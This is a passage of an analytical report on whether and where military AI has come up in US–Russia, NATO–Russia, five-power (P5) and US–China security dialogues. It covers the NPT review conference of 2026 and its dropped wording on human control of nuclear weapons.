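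The second group's title names no weapon, which looks like a way around this disagreement. Russian officials could raise missile defence there, and the Americans could raise tactical nuclear weapons, without either government accepting that the subject belonged in a treaty. The day after the session, Ryabkov told an audience in Geneva that the two sides agreed on only a few points. He also called the American ideas "immature at this stage", since Washington had not finished reviewing its own nuclear policy.

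### Where AI could have come in

The phrase "capabilities and actions with strategic effects" defines a subject by its effects. A conventional missile qualifies if it can destroy a nuclear silo, and a cyberattack qualifies if it blinds an early-warning satellite. AI would qualify through what it does to other systems. Software that finds hidden missiles, for example, has a strategic effect whether or not anyone calls it AI, so the diplomats would have avoided a long argument about definitions.

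Autonomy could also have come up in discussions of the weapons that Washington wanted to limit, even if the agenda listed them only as delivery systems. One of Russia's new systems, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean without a crew. Radio travels badly through seawater, so Poseidon would presumably have to navigate autonomously for long periods. American negotiators would have had good reason to ask whether Moscow could recall one after launch, and what it would do if it lost contact.

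There is no public evidence that the two sides discussed AI at the talks. The September statement does not mention it. A senior American official told Reuters that the discussion was broad and covered a variety of issues, but did not list them. Outside analysts did not expect AI to be prominent either. Bugos thought the second group might take up long-range conventional missiles, hypersonic weapons and tactical nuclear weapons. The Deep Cuts Commission's *How the U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue Can and Must Make Progress* (2021), by American, Russian and German experts, recommended measures to prevent new arms races and to prepare for including other nuclear powers in reductions. Delegates may have mentioned AI, but only a participant's account could establish that.

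The second group had little time to work. When Sherman and Ryabkov met again in Geneva on 10 January 2022, Russia had massed troops around Ukraine and published draft treaties that would have stopped NATO from admitting new members. The Arms Control Association counted this meeting as the third round of the dialogue, but Russia's demands dominated it. The Americans offered to discuss missiles in Europe and the size of military exercises, while Ryabkov insisted on guarantees against NATO enlargement. Neither government appears to have published a readout of a meeting by either working group. Washington broke off the dialogue after the invasion on 24 February, eight months after Biden had estimated how long it would take to judge the talks.

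### The same two governments on autonomous weapons

While Sherman and Ryabkov were meeting on 30 September 2021, other American and Russian diplomats were in Geneva to discuss military autonomy explicitly. They belonged to a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 and decides by consensus, so either country can block a result.

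The main question in 2021 was whether to negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and both governments opposed one. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, was sufficient. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct that December. In 2019 both had accepted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

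The United States and Russia disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Russia defined the category as fully autonomous uncrewed devices, other than munitions, that carry out missions with no operator involved. Very few existing weapons would meet the Russian definition. A drone that chooses its own target under an operator's supervision could meet the American definition but not the Russian one. Russian diplomats accepted the principle of human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also leaves commanders considerable discretion.

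Even this limited agreement became harder to maintain after the invasion. In March 2022 Russia held up the group's agenda, so the experts had to meet informally. In December 2023 Russia voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views. The United States voted for it.

The UN group could not have replaced the stability dialogue. The group deals with conventional weapons and the law of war, so it is a poor place to discuss software that sorts missile warnings or helps find submarines. Those questions belonged with the second working group, and when that working group ended, the two countries had no bilateral forum for them.

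### NATO and Russia

The NATO–Russia Council dates from 2002. Russia sat in it as an equal member, instead of facing an alliance that had already settled its position, and the members decided by consensus. In one of the practical projects the Council ran in its better years, NATO members and Russia exchanged radar tracks of civil aircraft so that they could spot a hijacked plane before it crossed a border. The project was meant to counter terrorism, but it also gave the two sides some experience of comparing sensor data. Officers will need a similar habit of comparing data if the two sides' software ever produces conflicting results about the same object in the sky.

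NATO suspended all practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and the radar project stopped. The alliance kept the Council as a forum for ambassadors, and it met ten times between April 2016 and July 2019. The meetings mostly covered Ukraine, Afghanistan, missiles, and ways to avoid military accidents. At a meeting in July 2017, Russia briefed the allies on its upcoming Zapad exercise, and NATO briefed Russia on one of its own exercises. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Council ever discussed AI.

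The generals had a separate channel. NATO's supreme commander in Europe is always an American, who also commands US forces on the continent. General Curtis Scaparrotti held the post when he met Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, in April 2018 in Baku, Azerbaijan, a country in neither side's alliance. Scaparrotti's successor, Tod Wolters, met Gerasimov there in 2019 and again in February 2020. The short public summaries of these meetings concern exercises and avoiding incidents. From 2014 Congress barred spending on military cooperation with Russia, although it later made clear that talks to reduce the risk of conflict were acceptable.

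The offices that supported these contacts closed in 2021. That October NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission, whom it accused of being undeclared intelligence officers. On 18 October the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that Russia would suspend the whole mission and close NATO's military liaison office in Moscow. In the same week NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy, which set out principles for responsible use, such as making systems reliable and ensuring that people could switch them off. The closure of the Moscow office removed staff who might have explained the strategy to Russia.

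The NATO–Russia Council last met on 12 January 2022, two days after the Geneva session between Sherman and Ryabkov. The meeting lasted about four hours. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO secretary-general, told reporters that the allies had offered further talks on the transparency of exercises, dangerous military incidents, threats in space and cyberspace, and limits on missiles. They had also suggested reopening NATO's office in Moscow and Russia's in Brussels. He did not list AI, though autonomous aircraft and vessels could easily have come up under dangerous incidents. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko, who led the Russian delegation, would not commit to a schedule of meetings.

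### What remained after the invasion

The Pentagon opened a deconfliction line with the Russian defence ministry on 1 March 2022 to prevent miscalculation, incidents and escalation while the two forces operated close together around Ukraine. The American end is at US European Command in Stuttgart. American staff tested the line regularly and the Russians answered, but by that November the Americans had used it only once, to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Neither side used it when a missile landed in Poland that month and killed two people.

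Senior officials preferred to talk by telephone. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, in May 2022, twice that October and again in March 2023. The March call, and another that day between the two countries' most senior military officers, came a day after a Russian fighter and an American drone collided over the Black Sea. These calls are the best available example of how Washington and Moscow handle a clash involving an uncrewed aircraft. An operator was flying the drone remotely, so the Americans could explain its actions more fully than if software had been choosing its course.

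The end of New START deprived American and Russian officials of another place to meet. Bugos notes that the commission overseeing the treaty resumed its meetings in October 2021, after a long break for the pandemic, but that on-site inspections did not resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had inspected the other's bases for almost six years. The launch notices under the 1988 agreement continued.

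### The military dialogue of 2026

Some contact had resumed in 2025 as part of President Donald Trump's effort to end the war in Ukraine. In September, American officers watched part of the joint Russian-Belarusian Zapad exercise in Belarus. In November, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll met Russian officials in Abu Dhabi.

A more formal step followed on the day New START expired, when the US military announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore high-level dialogue between their armed forces (Reuters, *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks*, 2026). The agreement came out of two days of negotiations on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. According to CBS News, the American participants were Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, Driscoll, and General Alexus Grynkewich, who holds the same two European commands that Scaparrotti and Wolters held.

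AP's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) described the dialogue as the first in more than four years and dated its suspension to late 2021. Reuters placed the halt just before the invasion. Austin and Shoigu spoke by phone in 2022 and 2023, so both agencies must mean a regular dialogue rather than occasional calls when something had gone wrong. The February agreement promised to restore regular dialogue, which a subject as technical as AI would need.

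An analysis in The Moscow Times (2026) gives two reasons for choosing Grynkewich over the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is Gerasimov's direct counterpart. Trump was apparently more comfortable with Grynkewich, and Grynkewich commands the forces that deter Russia in Europe and that train and assist the Ukrainians. He is well placed to discuss a ceasefire line or an incident over the Baltic. He has much less authority over nuclear warning systems or how the Pentagon develops AI, so his channel seems better suited to discussing autonomous weapons in the field than AI in command centres.

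Public accounts of the dialogue link it to Ukraine and to avoiding misunderstandings, and do not mention AI. In November 2026 Grynkewich expected the Abu Dhabi talks to build on earlier progress on military questions, according to *Главком сил НАТО в Европе рассчитывает на прогресс в военных переговорах* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Kazakov (2026), in *Гринкевич призвал сохранять каналы связи для предотвращения недопонимания с РФ*, reports that Grynkewich told the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* that open channels help prevent misunderstanding between Russia and NATO.

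Russia and NATO have not revived the Council, but they can still reach each other. Grushko said in October that an emergency channel exists and that Russia uses it when necessary (quoted in Kommersant's *МИД России*, 2026). He did not say who answers for NATO. US–Russia and NATO–Russia contacts also overlap, because Grynkewich holds both an American and a NATO command, and a Russian general who speaks to him about American forces is also speaking to NATO's commander.

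### Moscow's objection to separate subjects

The military dialogue has not revived the stability talks. Ryabkov said in June 2026 that no dialogue on strategic stability existed, as RT reported in *Рябков заявил об отсутствии диалога России и США по стратегической стабильности* (2026). By October, American and Russian diplomats were still meeting only occasionally, on the margins of events such as the UN General Assembly, according to Govorit Moskva's *Рябков указал на отсутствие диалога России и США по теме контроля* (2026). Ryabkov thought that France's turn as coordinator of the five recognised nuclear powers might lead to some new contacts of this kind.

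Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov wanted a clear improvement in American policy towards Russia before any further dialogue, according to *俄副外长：俄美无双边军控对话* (Wang, 2026). He also objected to Washington picking whichever strategic stability issue it currently needs to discuss, such as nuclear testing, out of the broader agenda. Russia took the same position in 2021, when it wanted talks to cover every relevant weapon together. This position would be a serious obstacle to separate talks on AI. If the United States proposed such talks, as it has to China, Moscow would probably reply that AI belongs in a package with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons, which would revive the two sides' long-standing disagreement over what to negotiate together.

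Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on a four-point declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first three-way summit of their countries. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they also set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

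In his own remarks, Xi said that the three countries should "establish crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*). The declaration contains no such commitment. Trump and Putin also met alone for about forty minutes, and the Kremlin said they talked mostly about Ukraine.

Russian officials then gave different impressions of what would follow. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. He added that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). These could include AI, but in the published remarks he did not say which weapons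 he meant. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov sounded more positive on 25 November, saying that the three foreign ministries would continue work on the subjects the presidents had discussed, possibly including nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

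## Five-power talks on nuclear risk and new technologies

After Washington broke off the stability talks in February 2022, American and Russian officials still met with officials from China, France and the United Kingdom in the P5 process. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises these five states as nuclear powers. All five governments have separately endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, but they have not published a joint commitment to it. They could have done so in May 2026, when the treaty's members tried to agree on a text that mentioned human control, but the wording was removed from the draft after Russia objected.

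### How the P5 process works

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary used the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to propose the first meeting. Officials from the five states met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) reprints the joint statements from that conference and the next six, up to 2016. The delegates discussed much the same subjects from year to year: nuclear testing, ways of verifying disarmament, and their doctrines, or policies on when they might use nuclear weapons.

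The five governments take turns as chair. The chair convenes the meetings, and in recent years outsiders have had to rely mostly on the chair's short notices to learn about them. Senior officials attend the main conferences, while experts meet separately on narrower subjects such as the detection of nuclear tests. Some meetings have included visits, such as the delegates' 2012 tour of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles missile launch notices.

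The best-known product of the process is a glossary of nuclear terms. The five states set up a working group for it in 2011, led by China, and the first edition came out in 2015. A common vocabulary helps officials who work in four languages and may translate a word like "deterrence" differently. But the glossary took four years, which is a long time for words that all five governments already used, and a glossary of military AI would have to cover terms whose meaning is still in dispute.

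The five take no votes, so a joint statement needs the consent of every government. Their calendar follows the NPT's review conferences, which the treaty's 191 members hold about every five years. The treaty obliges the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and at these conferences the other members ask what the five have done. The P5 process gives them something to report, which helps keep the meetings going when relations are bad.

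### The January 2022 statement

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. They also said they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state, and that they would strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use.

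The leaders did not mention AI, though their statement arguably covers part of the problem, because an accidental launch caused by faulty software would count as unintended use. But the statement lets each government choose its own precautions without having to report on them. The leaders also made no promise about first use, set no limits on weapons, and created no hotline or timetable for further talks.

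Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Since then each side has accused the other of abandoning the statement. Russia says it initiated the text, and its ambassador complained in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026) that the three Western nuclear powers were moving away from it. China still wants all five to carry it out. The text is general enough for every signatory to claim that it has complied.

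### "Informing and executing"

The human-control pledge entered five-power diplomacy through a working paper by only three of the five powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) is dated 29 July, three days before that year's review conference opened. It lists nine practices for reducing nuclear risk. The seventh is to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

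The pledge covers much more than the moment of decision. Satellites and radars first detect something, and software combines their signals. Officers judge whether it is an attack, and advisers brief the leader, who decides. Other officers then check that the order is genuine and pass it to the crews who would launch the missiles. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warning and the briefing, where AI is most likely to be useful, and "executing" extends it through to the launch.

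The word "critical" weakens the pledge. Suppose a program filters radar returns and discards those it classifies as birds or debris. Officers never see the discarded returns, so the program influences what the leader hears, but a government could say that filtering is routine and falls outside the pledge. "Involvement" is also easier to satisfy than control, since an officer who merely acknowledges an alert is involved. The three governments described the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, which suggests they did not expect to change anything, and they offered no way for others to verify compliance.

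Two of the other practices address the same danger. The three governments said they had procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. Faster software could help this aim if the minutes it saves go to the leader, or harm it if they are used to set an earlier deadline for launching. The governments also offered to work on secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states, which they called a "modest step".

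Russia was unlikely to sign this paper, because its opening paragraph condemned the "war of aggression against Ukraine" and told Moscow to stop its nuclear threats. China did not join either. The two countries also did not support the text on military AI that about 60 states backed at a conference in Seoul in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were the only permanent members of the UN Security Council to back it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI.

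In the US–China statement of November 2024, China accepted a narrower promise than the one three Western powers had written without it, and it did not join their text. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists all five powers as having announced or made commitments to the human-in-the-loop principle. They disagree about how much of the nuclear decision chain it should cover and whether to put it in a shared document.

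### AI under successive chairs

The P5 meetings continued during the war in Ukraine. The United States held the chair after the 2022 review conference, and Russia took over in 2023. Russian officials convened working-level meetings in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July. Their notices give the dates, places and participants but not the subjects discussed.

China was more forthcoming when its turn came. After experts met in Dubai on 4 December 2024, it reported a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines, which the participants thought useful for avoiding miscalculation. The subject suited Beijing, which wants the other powers to renounce first use of nuclear weapons and would naturally start by asking when they would use them.

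The United Kingdom took over in September 2025 and held two meetings by the end of the year. Its report to the 2026 review conference mentions doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, and practical steps to reduce it. Diplomats cited in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) said the five had met again in Casablanca shortly before the conference but were unlikely to issue a joint statement there.

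None of these notices mentions AI. The Future of Life Institute stated in February 2025 that the official process does not include discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. That may be too definite, because an expert explaining a country's doctrine could well be asked how its warning systems work, and the heading "perceptions of strategic risk" could cover almost any technology. But no chair has presented AI as a subject of the talks. Elsewhere, AI appeared in 2025 on the agendas of intergovernmental forums both inside and outside the United Nations, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

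Non-government experts from the five countries have discussed AI directly in track 2 talks. The Normandy P5 Initiative, run by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, with a Geneva institute, has brought them together since 2021. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the group held a session on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in December 2023 and returned to the subject online in June 2024. Britain's chair also supported a Young Professionals Network, which is meant to produce new ideas from academics and civil society in the five countries. An official who wanted to raise AI could draw on this work.

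### The UN resolution and the 2026 review conference

States without nuclear weapons have pushed harder on AI than the five have. In autumn 2025, Mexico sponsored a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, calling on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over their command systems. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no nuclear power can block such a resolution alone, but its resolutions are only recommendations. A review conference works by consensus, so a single state's objection can block agreement there.

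The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May, which called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many delegations liked this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, but several wanted a more explicit requirement that humans control decisions about use. An army can control its warheads in the ordinary sense, by keeping them locked and guarded, while relying mostly on software to determine whether an attack is under way.

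*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters of human control. Cambodia argued that no government could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia replied that the reference to human control was unnecessary.

According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the 21 May draft dropped the previous draft's calls for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce risks from AI. The new draft offered only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, as one item in a list of subjects. It called on the five powers to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risk and added that no single set of measures would suit everyone. China had made much the same argument about transparency two weeks earlier.

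The other four states' share of the responsibility is less clear. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra agree that Russia objected, but they blame the nuclear-armed states as a group. They suspect these states of saving the issue as a bargaining chip for later negotiations, but offer no direct evidence of this. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already volunteered a broader pledge in 2022, so accepting this one would have added little to their commitments. But there is no sign that any of the three fought to keep the text.

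The five did work together on other parts of the document. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, they removed specific commitments that would have reduced the number of their weapons or the role these play in their defence. The final version ran to eight pages, down from 13. However, its passages on crisis communications and military-to-military engagement were fuller than those in the first draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five seem to have been more comfortable promising to talk than making commitments about how they run their forces.

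The conference did not adopt even this weaker document, for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, Iran refused, and on 22 May Viet decided not to put the text forward for adoption. This was the third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome. The members also lost a new procedure for questioning each of the five about its national report, which would have been an obvious occasion to ask about AI. The next review conference is in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028.

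### Why Russia might object to an easy promise

Russia's objection looks odd because a promise of human control requires no government to give up a weapon. Russia said only that the reference was unnecessary. It may simply have disliked adding to a text that it wanted to keep short. A more technical possible explanation is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. A commitment that covered "executing" decisions would invite questions about how much of Perimeter runs without people, but this is a guess about Russia's motive.

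Russia has been much more explicit about risk reduction in general. Belousov told the conference on 5 May that no model for reducing nuclear danger could work until the nuclear powers dealt with the "root causes" of their conflict. He blamed the West for that conflict, citing NATO's nuclear arrangements and France's plan to extend its deterrent to European partners. On this view, a separate agreement on AI would leave those causes in place. The three Western governments see the war in Ukraine as the main cause of the danger, so the two sides disagree about what has to change first.

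### China and no first use

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) sets out China's position. China wants the five powers to negotiate a treaty in which each promises not to use nuclear weapons first against the others. It also wants the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, to reduce them before others join in. It accepts transparency measures only if they are voluntary and do not compromise national security.

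China came close to getting a mention of no first use. The first draft in May called on all nuclear-weapon states to declare such a policy, but later drafts left it out. *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), by the British peace group Salisbury CND, attributes the initial inclusion to Chinese lobbying, non-aligned states and campaigners. The other four powers all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first in some circumstances, and America's allies in Europe and Asia rely partly on that option for their defence.

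Beijing could argue that its no-first-use proposal would also make AI less dangerous. If nobody expected a first strike, commanders would be under less pressure to automate their warning systems and react within minutes. But a leader who receives a false warning believes that the enemy has already fired, so launching in response would not seem to break a no-first-use promise. The 2022 three-power pledge addresses this case more directly, because it covers the information that reaches the leader. The two proposals would complement each other, but so far different states have sponsored them.

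### What five seats make possible

The format does have advantages. A government that agrees to discuss its warning software with a single rival may appear to have made a concession. If all five describe their practices, none has to go first as a favour to an adversary. China has particular reason to prefer this format to talks in which Washington treats it as the new Soviet Union, because the group includes Britain and France, whose arsenals are also much smaller than the American one. Russia can address every nuclear member of NATO together. Low publicity also helps experts raise difficult questions, because a chair's notice that mentions only "doctrines" does not reveal who asked them.

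The 2024 meetings are the best evidence for this. Russian and American officials met in Riyadh and Geneva while their bilateral stability talks were suspended, and neither government had to announce that those talks had resumed.

But the five cannot agree on what larger talks would be for. At the review conference, the US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw called for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability. He argued that all five have disarmament obligations, pointed to China's nuclear build-up and accused China of a banned test in 2020. Britain supported the proposal. In his speech to the conference, *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the British minister Doughty cited Russia's nuclear threats and China's opaque expansion as reasons for concern. On 21 May, France joined the United States and Britain in urging all nuclear-weapon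 states to take part, to promote "mutual transparency" and adopt concrete measures.

China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, had already rejected the American proposal, calling it an attempt to shift the responsibility of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. He said China had "no interest" in it. Russia and China both wanted Washington to consider Moscow's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year. Countryman (2025) had observed a year earlier, in *The Potential of the P5 Process*, that each of the five was good at blaming others for the lack of progress on disarmament.

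Under the consensus rule, any of these disputes can hold up a joint statement on an unrelated subject. A modest text on AI would require Russia to set aside its demand for a wider settlement, China to accept the text without a no-first-use pledge, and the three Western powers to sign beside Russia during or soon after a war they condemn. This is not impossible, since all five signed a joint statement in January 2022, when Russian troops were already massing around Ukraine, but that statement contained very few commitments that anyone could show they had broken.

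At Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders later promised a nuclear risk dialogue that leaves out Britain and France. This was a shift for China, which in April had dismissed Washington's idea of multilateral talks. France, which follows Britain as chair, now has to find a use for five-power meetings while the other three members prepare to talk among themselves.

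## Regular defence talks between the United States and China

China and the United States both attend the five-power meetings, but most of their military contact is bilateral. Defence officials plan the year's contacts and work on crisis procedures, naval and air officers review encounters at sea, and regional commanders and ministers speak when political relations allow. The American readouts of the last three rounds of policy talks do not mention AI, nor do the two sides' accounts of the crisis communication meeting in November 2026. The closest reference is the American side's mention of "strategic stability" in December 2025, a term broad enough to cover AI in nuclear command.

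### What each body does

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks deal with the relationship as a whole. A deputy assistant secretary from the Pentagon leads the American delegation, and a major general leads the Chinese one. The general is deputy director of the office that handles foreign relations for the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces. Each side complains about the other's conduct, states its policy on places such as Taiwan and Korea, and proposes further contacts. In practice, the talks mainly serve to schedule other meetings. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) reports that Michael Chase, then the American leader, urged the two sides to complete their outstanding meetings before the end of the year. Officials at this level can decide who will meet and when, but they are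 unlikely to settle anything about Taiwan, or to agree on rules for a new class of weapon unless their superiors have told them to.

Officers who sail and fly do more detailed work under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Their working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and again in Shanghai that November, alongside the annual meeting, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. They review the year's encounters against the agreed rules of behaviour, discuss how to make future ones safer, and choose topics for the following year. The forum can improve how crews apply a rule, but it did little for the two governments in its first serious test, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan in 2001. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites the crisis that followed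 as proof of the agreement's limits.

The rules come from one of two voluntary memoranda of 2014; the other covers notification. Neither memorandum can settle who was at fault in a collision, but the rules give the maritime officers a common text to argue from. According to War on the Rocks, they originated when relations were poor, after Washington had indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties and Beijing had walked out of a joint working group on cybersecurity.

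The crisis communication working group also began during a quarrel, in 2020, after disputes over the pandemic, the expulsion of American journalists and the closure of the Chinese consulate in Houston. Cynthia Carras, a principal director from the Pentagon's policy office, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the latest meeting. The group discusses only how the two militaries would reach each other in an emergency and what they would say first. It can draft procedures for superiors to approve. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but the one in November 2026 was only the fourth in six years.

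The working group is now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, and the word "Prevention" matters to Beijing. According to China-US Focus, a commentary website on the relationship, Washington gives priority to managing crises and Beijing to preventing them. The United States expects its ships and aircraft to keep operating near China, so it wants procedures for handling incidents. Chinese officials see those patrols as the source of the danger. Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* recounts that, before the channels reopened, they wanted the Americans to ease patrols and surveillance off China's coasts. The same disagreement would probably carry over to AI. If an American uncrewed boat behaved unexpectedly, American officers would want to know whom to call, while Chinese officers would question its presence near China.

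Theatre commanders, who run all the forces in a region, have the most direct authority over an encounter. Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke on 9 September 2024 with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. Either man could immediately order his units to keep further apart. However, they have no fixed schedule for talks. In 2026 General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command faces Taiwan, attended a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, which the US Pacific command co-hosted. The Chinese defence ministry said his delegation held bilateral meetings with representatives of several countries, including the United States, but the Global Times report does not identify the Americans or the topics discussed.

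Defence ministers rank above all of these bodies, and either minister could easily add AI to a lower body's agenda. But it is doubtful that a Chinese minister would do so without a decision from Xi Jinping.

### From the 2023 summit to the 18th policy talks

China had suspended the theatre commanders' talks, the policy talks and the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. Relations worsened further in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* (2024) describes the recovery of military dialogue as slow. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue at their summit near San Francisco on 15 November 2023.

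The channels then reopened one at a time. The two countries' most senior officers held a video call on 21 December. Chase met Major General Song Yanchao at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024 for the 17th policy talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). The maritime officers met in early April. On 16 April Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke for the first time with Admiral Dong Jun, China's new defence minister. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, describes this call as nearly completing a "first lap" of the meetings the presidents had agreed on. A senior American official told reporters that the Chinese were asking for nothing in return for the exchanges and the Americans were offering nothing.

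Austin and Dong met in person on 31 May at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence forum in Singapore. The presidents' agreement also covered a line between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and Chinese commanders (Teng and Abbugao, 2024), which took the longest to set up. It was apparently still missing seven months after the summit, and China-US Focus wrote that Washington would not consider the agreement fulfilled without it. Paparo and Wu, the officers who would have to deal with a collision in the South China Sea, first spoke almost ten months after the summit.

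American officials said that Chinese forces stopped behaving unsafely around US ships and aircraft in November 2023. The talks are unlikely to have caused this, because the policy officials had not yet met and the maritime officers would not meet for months. A more likely explanation is that China's leaders ordered the change to suit the summit. Chinese vessels kept harassing Philippine ships during this period. They fired water cannon at boats supplying an outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and disabled one of them.

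Chase went to Beijing for the 18th policy talks on 14 and 15 September 2024, five days after the commanders' call. He met Major General Ye Jiang, Song's successor. According to the readout, Chase welcomed the year's contacts, but most of the readout covers disagreements, including a new complaint about Chinese support for Russia's arms industry.

### The 19th policy talks and the contacts of 2026

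The next round of policy talks came fifteen months later. Dong declined to meet Austin in November 2024, and the American administration then changed. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) calls Dong's refusal the first breakdown in a year. *Don't Blink*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that contact between the leaders sets the direction for lower-level channels. The leaders had little contact in the first half of 2025. April's tariff increases made a summit less likely, and for several weeks neither leader wanted to be the first to offer even low-level trade talks.

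The dates of the policy talks fit this account. The 17th round began 54 days after Biden and Xi met. President Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and the 19th round began 46 days later. These are only two cases, and no summit took place shortly before the 18th round, but they suggest that a new subject such as AI would have its best chance in the two months after the presidents mention it.

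Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia the day after the South Korea summit. AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) reports that Hegseth then announced they had agreed on military channels to "deconflict and deescalate". Global Times's headline about the meeting was instead Dong's demand that Washington take a clear stance against Taiwanese independence, so neither account alone gives a good idea of what the ministers discussed.

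In Washington that December, Alvaro Smith, Chase's successor, told Ye Jiang that the Pentagon supported "a wider range" of military communications. The U.S. Department of War says their purpose is strategic stability, and deconfliction and de-escalation in a crisis. Smith also called American interests in the region significant but "scoped and reasonable", and said his department was ready to defend them.

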